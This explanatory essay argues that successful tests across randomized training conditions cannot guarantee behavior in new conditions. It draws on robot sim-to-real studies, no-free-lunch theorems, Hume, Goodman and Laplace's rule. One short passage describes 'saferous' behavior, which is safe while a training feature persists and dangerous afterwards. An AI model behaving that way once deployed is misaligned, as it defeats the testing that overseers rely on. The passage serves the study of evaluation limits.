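# Why Training Across Many Conditions Cannot Guarantee Behavior in New Ones

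## Randomized training and three kinds of new condition

Domain randomization trains a controller, usually for a robot, in computer simulations whose details change at random from one trial to the next. Engineers have used it for drones, walking machines and robotic hands, and controllers trained only in simulation can often handle real objects. Its characteristic failure is that a controller succeeds in thousands of randomly varied simulations and then fails in a setting that differs in some respect nobody thought to vary. This is a case of what philosophers call the problem of induction, the question of what justifies reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. The problem arises for any system that learns from a sample of conditions, including language models, which developers test on large sets of prompts before release.

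Suppose a robot arm has to push a box across a table onto a painted mark. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps observations (joint angles, the position of the box) to actions (motor commands). The *environment* is everything outside the policy that affects the outcome, including the physics of the box and table, the sensors, other agents nearby, and the arm's own motors and battery, which are easy to mistake for part of the policy. A *simulator* is a program that approximates the environment. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from the starting position to a time limit.

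Policies like this learn by trial and error, so they need many episodes. The closest published counterpart to the box example is *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), in which a seven-jointed arm learned to push a puck to a target. Each policy trained on about 100 million simulated time steps of roughly 0.04 seconds each. One physical arm would have needed about 46 days of continuous pushing to do the same, while the simulation took about eight hours on a cluster of 100 processor cores.

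### How the training works

The engineers first choose which properties of the simulator to vary. For the box, suppose these are its mass and its friction against the table. The puck experiment varied 95 parameters, including the mass of each link of the arm, the damping of each joint, the height of the table and the delay between commands.

Next they choose a range for each parameter and a way of drawing values from it. For example, the box might weigh between 1 and 3 kilograms and have a friction coefficient between 0.2 and 0.6, with all values equally likely. These choices require judgment, and they define the *training distribution*, the probability distribution from which the training environments come. The real puck weighed about 0.2 kilograms, and the researchers varied its simulated mass from 0.1 to 0.4.

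At the start of every episode, the simulator draws a value for each parameter and holds it until the episode ends. One episode has a 1.4-kilogram box with friction 0.51, and the next has a 2.7-kilogram box with friction 0.23. The policy does not receive these values. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021) note in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* that drawing once per episode is the most common practice but has no rigorous theoretical justification. Redrawing at every step would usually require rebuilding the simulated scene each time.

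Finally, a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise its *return*, the total reward it collects in an episode, averaged over the draws. In the puck experiment the reward was 0 for every step with the puck at its target and −1 for every other step, so a higher return meant a faster and steadier push. If R(π, ξ) is the expected return of policy π in an environment with parameter values ξ, training seeks the π that maximizes

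E[R(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from the training distribution.

In practice the algorithm estimates that expectation from the episodes it has run.

A policy with memory can do better on this objective because the first few pushes reveal whether the box is heavy. On the real arm, the puck policy with memory succeeded in 89% of 28 trials. A simpler policy without memory succeeded in 67% of 12 trials, and the same simple policy, trained without randomization, failed all 10 of its trials. The fair comparison is between the last two policies, which differ only in whether their training was randomized.

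*AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies the method to language-model agents that call software tools, rather than to robots. Noisy text replaces sensor noise, temporary errors from a web service replace faulty motors, and irrelevant tools replace clutter on the table.

### The hope behind it

In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) hypothesized that if simulated scenes differ enough from one another, reality may appear to a network as "just another variation". They tested this on a vision task in which a network had to locate an object on a table from a single camera image. In training, they randomized the camera position, lights, distracting objects and surface textures. They made no attempt at realism, giving tables and objects random colors, gradients and checker patterns.

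On 480 webcam photographs, the detectors were off by about 1.5 centimeters on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimeters on simulated images. This was accurate enough for grasping, and in the robot trials of *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, an arm that relied on two of the detectors picked up its target in 38 of 40 attempts. But the error was three to five times larger than in simulation, so the network did not handle the photographs quite as well as another variation of the simulated images.

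The idea is older than deep learning. Muratore and colleagues trace the roots of randomized simulation to the Monte Carlo method of 1949, which computes results from repeated random sampling. They credit Jakobi and co-workers with arguably the first transfer from simulation to a real robot, in 1995, after training with random noise on the sensors and motors. In follow-up work in 1997, Jakobi hypothesized that a controller that has evolved to succeed reliably in simulation will also work in reality, however inaccurate or incomplete the simulation is. Tobin and colleagues were more cautious and listed effects that the physics simulators of the time did not capture, such as bending parts, play in the gears, wear, and the behavior of fluids.

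### A new box, a heavier box, a leaking box

Suppose the box-pushing policy has succeeded in 10,000 simulated episodes, and somebody now puts a box on the table that it has never met.

The box might weigh 2.13 kilograms and have a friction coefficient of 0.37. No training episode used exactly these values, but many used values slightly above and below them. This is a *fresh draw*, an environment not seen in training but drawn from the training distribution.

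The box might instead weigh 5 kilograms, with friction 0.5. This is an *out-of-range condition*, where a randomized parameter takes a value outside the range used in training. To start a box sliding on a level table, the arm must push with a force equal to the friction coefficient times the weight. The heaviest, highest-friction box in training needed 0.6 × 3 × 9.8, or about 17.6 newtons, and the new one needs 24.5. A policy that never pushes harder than 18 newtons lost no points for that limit in training, but it will fail to move this box. Another policy, which keeps pushing harder until the box moves, could have earned the same score in training and would succeed here.

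Or the box might weigh 2.5 kilograms, hold water, and leak. The leak is an *unmodeled factor*, meaning something that affects the outcome but has no parameter in the simulator. The mass may fall from 2.5 to 1.5 kilograms during the push and stay within the training range throughout. But the simulator kept mass constant within each episode, so a policy that estimates the mass of the box from its first pushes and relies on that estimate will push too hard by the end. The water also changes the friction along the box's path. Widening the ranges for mass and friction does not solve these problems. Engineers who have thought of leaks can add a leak parameter and train over a range of its values, but the simulator will still lack any factors they have not thought of.

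From here on, a *genuinely novel condition* means an out-of-range condition or one that involves an unmodeled factor. A fresh draw does not count, however unfamiliar it looks.

Real hardware is normally affected by factors that the simulator leaves out. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, give the battery as an example. Its voltage sags under load and varies with temperature and age, which simulators rarely represent, and the motors then deliver less torque than the policy learned to rely on. They conclude that successful transfer is "not guaranteed". As a partial remedy, builders of current systems add general-purpose disturbances during training. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) describes random shoves and brief losses of joint torque, on top of randomized friction. Such disturbances cover unmodeled factors that affect the robot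 in similar ways. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, a narrow distribution of training conditions can miss the conditions of deployment, an overly broad one wastes capacity, and neither covers unmodeled contact or execution effects, so engineers must test transfer on the real system.

The puck experiment provides evidence on both sides. When the researchers stopped randomizing the delay between commands, success on the real arm fell from 89% to 29%. Without simulated sensor noise it fell to 25%, and with the puck's friction held fixed, to 48%. The samples are small, at 12 to 27 trials, but the drops are large, and each shows that the policy did worse when training left out a factor that mattered. The researchers also attached a packet of chips, which they had not simulated, to the underside of the puck. This lowered its friction and changed how it met the table. The policy trained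 with full randomization still succeeded 91% of the time. Randomizing friction and damping seems to have made it flexible enough to cope with the packet, though that success does not carry over to a leak.

### What "unseen" can mean

The phrase "tested on unseen environments" could describe any of these three situations. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sorts the field's benchmarks along similar lines. The standard protocol for Procgen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels, trains a policy on 200 levels and tests it on the full distribution they came from, so the unseen levels are fresh draws. Other benchmarks let researchers set a parameter outside its training range, and transfer from simulator to reality is a further case.

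Researchers use "OOD" (out-of-distribution) for several different tests, so the label alone does not show which kind of new condition was tested. In *HORIZON* (2026), it refers to a stress test in which the simulated physical shifts all go beyond nominal real-world operating ranges. That test is demanding, but the simulator already has a setting for every one of those shifts. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports success in simulated out-of-distribution scenes separately from success on the physical robot, so readers can see which claim each figure supports.

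### The inference and its missing premise

The reasoning from training to deployment has this form:

*Premise.* The policy succeeded in all n sampled environments.

*Conclusion.* The policy will succeed in the next environment.

The conclusion does not follow, whatever the size of n. Something has to connect the next environment to the sampled ones. This would do it:

*Missing premise.* The next environment matches at least one sampled environment in every respect that affects whether the policy succeeds.

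That is a strong claim, and people who rely on the inference seldom state it. Weaker premises support only weaker conclusions. For example, if the next environment is another independent draw, the n successes support an upper bound on how often the policy fails, but they don't guarantee success on the next box.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, formalize a premise of this kind. They treat the simulator as a set of possible environments, one for each setting of the parameters, and assume that the real environment is in the set. They compare the policy with memory that does best on average over the set to the best possible policy for the real environment. Over an episode of H steps, the first policy's shortfall could be as large as H, but they prove that it grows only about as fast as the square root of H if the set is finite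 or varies smoothly, and more slowly still if the set is finite and its members are clearly distinguishable. The proof also requires that the robot can get from any state to any other in a bounded expected time, which fails if the box can fall off the table for good. The theorem covers training without any real-world data and explains a good deal of the method's success. But no setting of mass and friction reproduces a leaking box, so for that box the assumption is false and the theorem does not apply.

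More simulation cannot supply the premise. The 10,000 successful episodes fit the hypothesis that the policy can push any box as well as they fit the hypothesis that it can push any box except a leaking one. Even ten million successful episodes with dry boxes would not rule out either. When several rules fit all the evidence but disagree about unseen cases, the situation is called *underdetermination*. Machine-learning papers call a training pipeline with this property *underspecified*. What a learner does in the unseen cases then depends on its *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes it choose one rule over another when both fit the data. The no-free-lunch theorems show that no inductive bias is better than the rest across all possible worlds.

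Researchers who study learning formally have reached the same conclusion in other ways. Arjovsky (2021), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, considers a translation program trained on old United Nations documents. He contrasts testing it on new UN documents with testing it on ordinary users' requests, and calls the second kind of problem "unsolvable without assumptions on the task at hand". Kirk and colleagues think it is almost certainly impossible to prove guarantees from only the fact that training and test environments belong to one family. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, study policies that copy an expert's demonstrations. They observe that if the situations the expert meets in the new environment never occur in the old one, even infinite training data cannot determine what the expert would do there. Their example is a car that has learned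 to drive only on dry, sunny roads and then enters a blizzard. They propose letting the policy stop when rules that fit the training data disagree about what to do next. This method requires recordings of the expert in the new environment, but not the expert's actions.

### Averages, worst cases and guarantees

Training maximizes average performance, which can hide a condition in which the policy always fails. Suppose the arm cannot move any box that is heavier than 2.8 kilograms and has friction above 0.56. Each limit marks the top tenth of its range, so one draw in a hundred exceeds both. The policy then succeeds in 99% of episodes, but its worst-case success rate is zero. In a hospital or warehouse that stocks heavy boxes with rubber feet, the arm would fail on those boxes every time. Some researchers therefore train for the worst case in a specified set of environments, which is called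 robust reinforcement learning. If training succeeds, the policy can move these boxes too, but the set still has limits, and the 5-kilogram box lies outside them.

A claim about an average or a worst case can be guaranteed or only reasonable to expect. A *guarantee* follows from the evidence and stated assumptions. A reasonable expectation is favored by the evidence but could still be false even if all the evidence and assumptions are correct. Chen and colleagues have a guarantee, provided the real environment is in their set. After the trials with the packet of chips, an engineer could reasonably expect the puck policy to cope with a strip of felt, but would have no guarantee.

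A reasonable expectation of success may be enough for a robot that pushes boxes, but systems whose failure would do more harm need stronger justification. In aviation, nuclear power and now AI development, engineers justify deployment with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. If the evidence consists of successful tests, the argument must also give a reason to think the tests resemble that setting.

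## A function on nineteen values: induction and the no-free-lunch theorems

A counting argument proves that successful tests alone leave the next case open. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an example that a reader can check by hand. An unknown function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range. Somebody observes that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. What does it return for 0?

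The three observations fit 19^16 functions, about 288 quintillion, which split evenly over the 19 possible answers. Most people would guess 0, since the rule "return the input" fits everything so far, but about 15 quintillion of these functions return 0 and exactly as many return each of the other 18 answers.

Some of these rivals are easy to write down. Take arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by 19, so that 20 counts as 1 and −1 counts as 18, and consider

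f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11).

At 4, 8 and 11 one of the brackets is zero, so f₂ returns its input, just as the obvious rule f₁(x) = x does. At 0 the brackets multiply to −352, which is 9 modulo 19. So f₂ fits all the evidence but gives 9 at 0, where f₁ gives 0.

### The counting proof

Suppose there are n inputs and k possible outputs. A function is then a table with n entries, each holding one of the k outputs, so there are k^n possible tables.

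Observing the function at m inputs fixes m entries of its table. Each of the other n − m entries can still hold any of the k outputs, whatever the rest of the table contains, so k^(n−m) tables fit the observations.

If we fix the output for one unobserved input, n − m − 1 entries remain free, so k^(n−m−1) of the fitting tables have that output for that input. This count doesn't depend on which output we chose, so each possible output for that input appears in 1/k of the fitting tables.

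With n and k both 19 and m equal to 3, 19^16 functions fit the observations, and 19^15 of them give each possible answer at any particular unobserved input. Further observations reduce the number of fitting functions, but those that remain are still divided equally among the 19 answers. Someone who has observed 18 of the 19 inputs still has 19 fitting functions, one for each possible answer at the last input.

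The problem can remain even if we allow only functions with simple formulas. Suppose the function must be a polynomial of degree at most three. Of the 130,321 such functions, only 19 fit the observations, namely x + c(x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) for c from 0 to 18. At 0 they return 9c, which takes each of the 19 values exactly once, so the split is still even. If the function must be a straight line, a₁x + a₀, then only f₁ fits, and its value at 0 must be 0. Two observations would have been enough to determine this. But the certainty comes from the assumption, because three points on a line do not prove that the function is a line.

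Statisticians often prefer a small class of candidate rules, because a rule from a small class is less likely to fit the data by luck. Here, size gives no reason to prefer the lines. There are 361 of them, and Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the class x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀ also has 361 members, including f₂ but not f₁. However, somebody could have guessed f₁ after the first observation and then watched it predict the other two correctly. Nobody could have singled out f₂ before seeing all three observed inputs, because they are built into its formula. That is a sensible reason to bet on f₁, although it doesn't change the count.

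### Twenty conditions, pass or fail

The same proof applies to testing a policy. Take the box-pushing arm from the previous section and 20 conditions, such as a dry 2-kilogram box, a box on a tilted table and a leaking box. Suppose the trained policy either passes or fails in each condition, with the same result every time. Its full record is a table of 20 entries, each pass or fail, so there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible records.

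If the policy passes the first 15 conditions, 2^5 = 32 possible records remain. Sixteen of them contain a failure in the sixteenth condition, and 31 contain a failure somewhere in the last five. After 19 passes, two possible records remain, and one contains a failure in the twentieth condition.

Each test thus eliminates half of the surviving records, and half of those left always fail the next condition. The testing was still worthwhile, because after 19 passes the engineers know that the policy works in 19 conditions and can fail in only one. But the passes are not evidence about the last condition unless something connects it to the others.

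"One of two" is a count, and it becomes a probability only if we give the two records equal weight. The engineers may have excellent reasons to think one of them far more likely. The count alone proves that 19 passes do not guarantee a twentieth, and a single surviving record with a failure would be enough to prove that.

### Experience with earlier policies

An engineer could object that people judge a new policy partly by how earlier ones performed. Suppose her team has built nine earlier policies and tested each in all 20 conditions, and every policy that passed the first 15 also passed the last five. If a tenth policy has now passed the first 15, she could argue that this history is at least some evidence that it will pass the last five too.

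Ebtekar and colleagues prove that it does not, unless the engineer adds an assumption. If each of the 1,048,576 possible records gets its own number, the team's history becomes a table with ten entries, one for each policy, and each entry is one of these numbers. The table is again a function from a finite set of inputs to a finite set of outputs, so the counting proof applies to it. Knowing nine entries leaves the tenth free to be any of the 1,048,576 records. The tenth policy's 15 passes reduce these to 32, and 16 of the 32 fail the next condition, the same as when the team had no history.

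In general, suppose there are N problems, each a function with n inputs and k outputs, and a learner has seen the complete solutions to m of them. Then k^((N−m)n) combinations of the remaining functions are still possible, and each of the k^n candidates for the next function occurs in exactly k^((N−m−1)n) of them. The same proof applies one level up, to experience of how well solved problems have predicted new ones in the past.

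Evolution does not solve this problem either. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each computing one fixed function on the 19 values from birth. Each day brings a single input, and only the creatures that return it unchanged survive. The first three inputs are 4, 8 and 11, and the fourth is new. If the starting population contained every function in equal numbers, 1 in 19 of the remaining creatures survives the fourth day, which is pure chance. If it contained more creatures that compute simple functions such as f₁, the survivors do better. Ebtekar and colleagues think real biology was like the second case, because molecules fall into simple computing arrangements more readily than into complicated ones. So evolution can pass on a useful bias and sharpen it, but some bias had to be present at the start.

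### Hume and Goodman

David Hume described this difficulty without mathematics in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), where he asked, "What is the foundation of all conclusions from experience?" *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) credits that question with leading Bayes and Laplace to the first formal theories of inductive reasoning.

Hume argued that we cannot establish that the sun will rise tomorrow from the fact that it has risen every day so far. Logic alone cannot establish it, because a morning without a sunrise involves no contradiction. Experience cannot establish it either, because arguing that this regularity will continue since past ones usually have already assumes that the future resembles the past, which is what the argument needs to show.

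Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, treat the modern theorems as versions of the part about logic. Every learning method does badly in some possible situation, so there is no contradiction in supposing that it will do badly. On their reading, logic cannot establish even that a method will probably succeed, which is a stronger claim than that predictions sometimes fail. The result about earlier problems closely resembles the part about experience, but it relies on counting rather than a charge of circularity.

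The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954) that "the future resembles the past" is also ambiguous. Suppose we pick a future date and define a thing as "grue" if it is green and examined before that date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If we project "green" forward, we predict that emeralds first examined after the date will be green, but if we project "grue", we predict that they will be blue. Under both predictions the future resembles the past, but in different respects.

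Goodman answered the complaint that "grue" is a trick by arguing that its definition mentions a date only because we start from "green" and "blue". Suppose a thing is "bleen" if it is examined before the date and blue, or not examined before the date and green. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need the date to define "green", which means grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise. The function on 19 values has the same symmetry. Subtracting (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) from every function turns f₂ into x and f₁ into a cubic.

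Goodman's solution was that people are justified in projecting words like "green" because they have often projected them before. This describes well which predictions people accept as sound, but a record of past projections cannot guarantee the next one, for the same reason that the engineer's nine earlier policies could not.

For the arm, "can push any box except a leaking one" corresponds to "grue". Ebtekar and colleagues coin "saferous" for behavior that is safe as long as some feature of training persists and dangerous afterwards. They note that training on safe answers is equally training on saferous ones.

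### Wolpert's theorems

In the 1990s the computer scientist David Wolpert used this kind of counting to prove theorems about learning algorithms, which are procedures that take in observations and return predictions. Cullen Schaffer published a version in 1994 as a conservation law for generalization. The results became known as "no free lunch" theorems because an algorithm's good results on some problems are offset by bad results on others.

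Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the idea with a person who gets oatmeal every morning and tries to predict whether it will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories. There are 128 possible prediction methods, because a method must predict yes or no for each of seven possible pasts (one before the first day, two before the second and four before the third). Every method gets all three days right in exactly one history, makes one mistake in three histories, makes two mistakes in three, and gets all three days wrong in one.

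For any method, exactly one history produces a given sequence of hits and misses, such as hit, miss, hit, because the method's prediction and whether it was a hit or a miss together determine what happened each day. The eight histories therefore match the eight possible sequences one to one, whatever the method. The average error across the eight histories is one half for a careful method, for a reckless one, and for one that always predicts the opposite of what it has seen. Wolpert's theorems extend this to problems with many features and with chance in the labels, counting errors only on cases outside the training data.

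The no-free-lunch theorems also apply to testing. Researchers commonly choose among candidate algorithms by cross-validation, scoring each one on data held back from its training and keeping the best. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) compares a scientist who does this with one who keeps the worst. Over all possible problems, each scientist beats the other equally often. In the arm example, averaged over all possible records, an engineer who deploys the policy with the most failures in testing does as well on the untested conditions as one who deploys the policy with the fewest.

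Wolpert makes the same point about track records. Even if Professor Smith's algorithms have beaten Professor Jones's on most problems so far, there are as many possible worlds in which the ranking reverses as in which it holds. But Wolpert finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would choose the worst performer, and concludes that everybody relies on some assumption about which problems are likely to come up. He writes that nobody has yet formalized that assumption.

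### Does the average over all worlds matter?

The obvious objection to the no-free-lunch theorems is that an average over all possible worlds doesn't describe the one we live in. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that giving every possible labeling of the unseen cases equal weight amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, so it is unsurprising that no algorithm learns. George Boole noticed this in 1854. If every ball in a bag is equally likely to be black or white, independently of the others, then we learn nothing about the color of a ball we haven't drawn yet by drawing others and putting them back.

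If all 1,048,576 possible records on the 20 conditions were equally likely, a policy would pass 15 conditions in a row about once in 32,768 attempts, and only by chance. If policies pass 15 in a row more often than that, this is evidence against the equal weighting.

Wolpert replies that he never claimed the real world weights problems equally. He uses the uniform average as a tool for comparing algorithms, and he adds that showing the true weighting to be uneven does not show which algorithm it favors. He also proves a version that averages over all possible weightings, with the same outcome. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this second average gives every weighting equal weight, so it needs a defense just as much as the first. Wolpert's 1996 paper puts the burden of proof on users of an algorithm to show that the world suits it, while Sterkenburg and Grünwald put it on Wolpert to show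 why equal weights deserve special status.

The critics seem to me to have the better argument here. But the case against a guarantee does not depend on the average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald themselves accept a weaker theorem that does not use it: for every algorithm that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other algorithm does well.

*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot 2020) collects results of this kind for methods that predict an endless sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time. Say that a method succeeds on a sequence if, from some point on, it predicts every digit correctly. Then every method succeeds on only countably many sequences, meaning that they could all appear in a numbered list. The method and the digits up to its last mistake determine the rest of the sequence, and all the possible finite beginnings can be listed. The sequences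 on which the method fails are too many to list. The proof does not require any weighting of possible worlds.

### The simplicity of real data

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, make the most detailed case that the actual world is easier to learn from. They measure the structure in a dataset by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. Data drawn uniformly at random have almost no structure. The chance that a random string of digits has a description at least 20 bits shorter than itself is at most 1 in 524,288.

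Real data look different. Goldblum and colleagues trained neural networks on tables of data from several fields and on sets of small photographs, then used the networks to compress the correct labels. For most of the data sets, the compressed labels took up much less space than random labels would have, even counting the size of the network. They also rearranged tables, on subjects such as airline delays, into pictures and gave them to networks built for image recognition. These networks still compressed the correct labels better than random ones. Even untrained language models, with random weights, assigned higher probability to simple continuations of number sequences.

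This is strong evidence that the uniform average describes our world badly, and it helps explain why one kind of network does well on so many tasks. But it may not help with a new condition. Goldblum and colleagues' results concern learning problems that a learner cannot solve, which they distinguish from test cases outside the training distribution where a trained model breaks down.

The heavy box from the previous section shows why the difference matters. The policy with the 18-newton limit and the one that pushes until the box moves earned the same training score, and each has a short description. Both are possible in a world with simple laws, and a preference for simplicity does not obviously favor the one that can move the 5-kilogram box. If anything, a fixed limit is the simpler rule. Failures in new conditions usually have simple physical causes like this, and repeated trainings of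 the same network have shown that such failures happen in practice.

Goodman also raised the question of which language makes a description short. Ebtekar and colleagues agree with Goldblum and colleagues that real data have simple structure, but they ask what the data are simple relative to, and why. Pointing to simplicity's past success doesn't answer them, because it uses past problems as evidence about the next one, and their theorem removes that support. For strings of any fixed length, a suitable choice of programming language can make even the most general measure of simplicity favor whatever one likes. Wolpert writes more bluntly that people who argue from simplicity just assume a particular weighting of problems and then find that some algorithms suit it.

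Ebtekar and colleagues offer a replacement based on Solomonoff induction, which considers every program that could produce the data and gives shorter programs more weight. In their version, a program's length depends on what information is already available, for example to a computer with an internet connection. They prove that no other method can do much better than this predictor unless that method's code contains extra information about the data to come. Nobody can create such information at will, so nobody can reliably build a much better predictor.

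That guarantee is relative to other methods. The predictor may still be wrong about the leaking box, in which case no other method open to us would have been reliably much better. The authors acknowledge that they cannot be sure it will predict accurately. Also, no computer can run the full method, and the proof covers only predictions that assign probabilities. If a method must predict a plain 0 or 1 each time, there is always a sequence on which it gets every digit wrong, while one of the simple rules "always 0" and "always 1" gets at least half of them right.

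### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend learning algorithms differently. They argue that the theorems treat an algorithm as taking in only data, whereas many standard algorithms also take in a *model*, which here means the set of rules from which the algorithm may choose. The user supplies the model and is responsible for it. The user can demand that the algorithm do nearly as well as the model allows.

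Suppose engineers test 1,000 candidate policies in the same 10,000 environments, drawn independently from one distribution, and keep the policy with the fewest failures. Learning theory proves that, on average, its true failure rate exceeds that of the best candidate by at most √(ln 1000 / 20,000), or about 1.9 percentage points, whatever the distribution is. By the same mathematics, an engineer who keeps the policy with the most failures ends up, on average, within 1.9 points of the worst candidate. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that it is an "aberration" to call the two choices equally justified.

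This is compatible with Wolpert's theorems. Suppose a tester draws 15 of the 20 conditions at random. If a policy fails in five conditions, the chance that the draw misses all five is 1 in 15,504, so the tester will hardly ever approve such a policy. Yet once a particular policy has passed its 15 tests, 32 records remain possible, and 16 of them include a failure in any given untested condition. The learning theorist holds the policy's record fixed and asks how often random tests would mislead. Wolpert holds the test results fixed and asks which records are left. He argues that the second calculation is the relevant one because the tester knows the results but not the record. To get from a reliable procedure to confidence in this particular policy, the tester also needs some idea of how common bad policies were to begin with.

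I find the model-relative defense convincing within its limits, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald state openly. It requires the test environments and the later ones to come from the same distribution, or something close to that. It does not establish whether the best of the 1,000 candidates is any good, and the choice of model has to be justified by other means.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald do think this problem is more manageable than Hume's. Following the philosopher Elliott Sober, they observe that Hume moved invalidly from "every inductive inference needs some assumption" to "there is one assumption that every inductive inference needs", namely that nature is uniform. The engineers testing the arm need to assume only that the friction of this table stays within a certain range, which they can measure, and not that nature as a whole is uniform. Each such assumption rests on earlier inferences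 with assumptions of their own, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that the chain eventually leads back to Hume's problem.

### Laplace's rule and the assumption behind it

Under the even split, a policy that has passed 15 conditions has a 1/2 chance of passing the sixteenth. A rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a much higher figure. After s successes in n trials, it puts the chance of success in the next trial at (s + 1)/(n + 2). For 15 successes in 15 trials, that is 16/17, or about 94%.

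To derive the rule, suppose the policy has the same unknown probability p of passing each condition, independently of the others, and that at the start every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance of n passes in a row is the average of p^n over these values, which is 1/(n + 1). This gives 1/16 for 15 passes in a row and 1/17 for 16. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of a sixteenth pass after 15, which is 16/17.

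Both calculations start by giving every possibility equal weight. The even split gives the same weight to each of the 1,048,576 records. Laplace's rule gives 1/21 to each possible *number* of passes from 0 to 20, then divides that weight equally among the records with that number. The perfect record gets a full 1/21, while each of the 20 records with a single failure gets 1/420. After 19 passes, the perfect record is therefore 20 times as likely under Laplace's rule as the only other record still possible. Equal weighting cannot decide between the two methods, because each applies it to a different set of possibilities.

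Laplace's rule can learn from the tests because it assumes *exchangeability* and starts out uncertain about the pass rate. Exchangeability means that the probability of a record depends only on how many passes it contains, not on which conditions they fall in. Under this assumption, the tested and untested conditions share one pass rate, so if that rate is uncertain, results from the tested conditions are evidence about the untested ones. The even split is exchangeable too, but it fixes the shared rate at one half from the start, so no test result can change it.

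Exchangeability is a reasonable assumption if the simulator picks each environment at random from one distribution, because the order in which they arrive then carries no information and nothing distinguishes the sixteenth from the others. But an engineer who knows that 15 boxes were dry and the sixteenth leaks has no reason to treat the 16 as interchangeable. Without exchangeability, the 94% figure has no basis and might be too low or too high.

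Even where the assumption holds, it does not justify concluding that the policy always works. By Laplace's reasoning, the chance that a policy with n passes also passes the next M conditions is (n + 1)/(n + M + 1). After 15 passes, the chance that all of the remaining five succeed is 16/21, or 76%. After 10,000 passes, the chance of passing the next million is about 1%. Rathmanner and Hutter use the rule to illustrate the confirmation problem, which is that under many formal theories of induction, a universal law never gains much support, however many instances agree with it.

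An engineer can still have good grounds for predicting how the policy will handle the leaking box. She can calculate how much weight the box loses during a push and how much force the arm then needs, and she can check whether the policy adjusts its force when the resistance drops. This is better evidence than another thousand dry boxes because it concerns how the new condition differs. The kind of physical laws she relies on have held very widely, and the replies to the no-free-lunch theorems explain why it is reasonable to trust them. But each reply depends on an assumption linking the new condition to the old ones, which the 15 passes cannot establish. If her calculation leaves out the water on the table, the policy may fail even if all her premises are true.

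## Equal training scores, different behavior: Google's repeated trainings and the CoinRun agent

The counting argument proves that many rules fit any set of successful tests, but not that real training ever produces more than one of them. A learning algorithm's inductive bias might be so strong that it reaches the same rule every time, in which case the other rules would matter little in practice. Researchers can check this by retraining the same network and changing only the random numbers it starts from. When a team at Google did this, the networks scored nearly the same on ordinary tests but behaved differently on unusual ones.

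Philosophers of science discussed this problem, called underdetermination, long before anyone trained a neural network. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. Knowing only the prices and the total, we can tell that she didn't buy six oranges, but not whether she bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples.

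### Duhem, Quine and rival hypotheses

The usual starting point is the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* that physicists never test a hypothesis by itself, because they need further assumptions, for example about their instruments, to derive a prediction from it. His best-known example is Foucault's comparison of the speed of light in water and in air. Newton's theory that light consists of particles implied that light travels faster in water, and the wave theory implied the opposite. Foucault found that light travels faster in air. Duhem argued that this result showed that at least one of Newton's assumptions was wrong, but not which one. He added that refuting the particle theory would not have proved the wave theory, since light might be something else that nobody had imagined.

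In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the argument from physics to all knowledge. He pictured our beliefs as a web that touches experience only at its edges. Whatever we observe, we can keep any one belief if we change enough of the others.

Philosophers now separate two problems that Duhem and Quine conflated. *Holist* underdetermination arises after a failed prediction, when we know that at least one assumption is false but not which. If the box-pushing arm fails on a real table, the cause may be the simulated friction, the camera or the policy. *Contrastive* underdetermination arises even when every prediction succeeds, as with the box-pushing policy's 10,000 successes, because the same evidence may support other hypotheses equally well.

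Some philosophers think the problem is overrated. Larry Laudan objected that its defenders treat every logically possible response to the evidence as equally reasonable. Philip Kitcher asked to see an actual competitor: "give us a rival explanation, and we'll consider whether it is sufficiently serious". These are good objections to an argument that only shows rivals are possible. They are much weaker if one training program produces the rivals from the same data and by the same steps, because then nobody has grounds for preferring one to another.

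### One training procedure, many networks

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, most of them at Google, showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) that one training pipeline can produce many such rival models that do equally well on *held-out data*. These are examples from the training distribution that developers set aside for testing.

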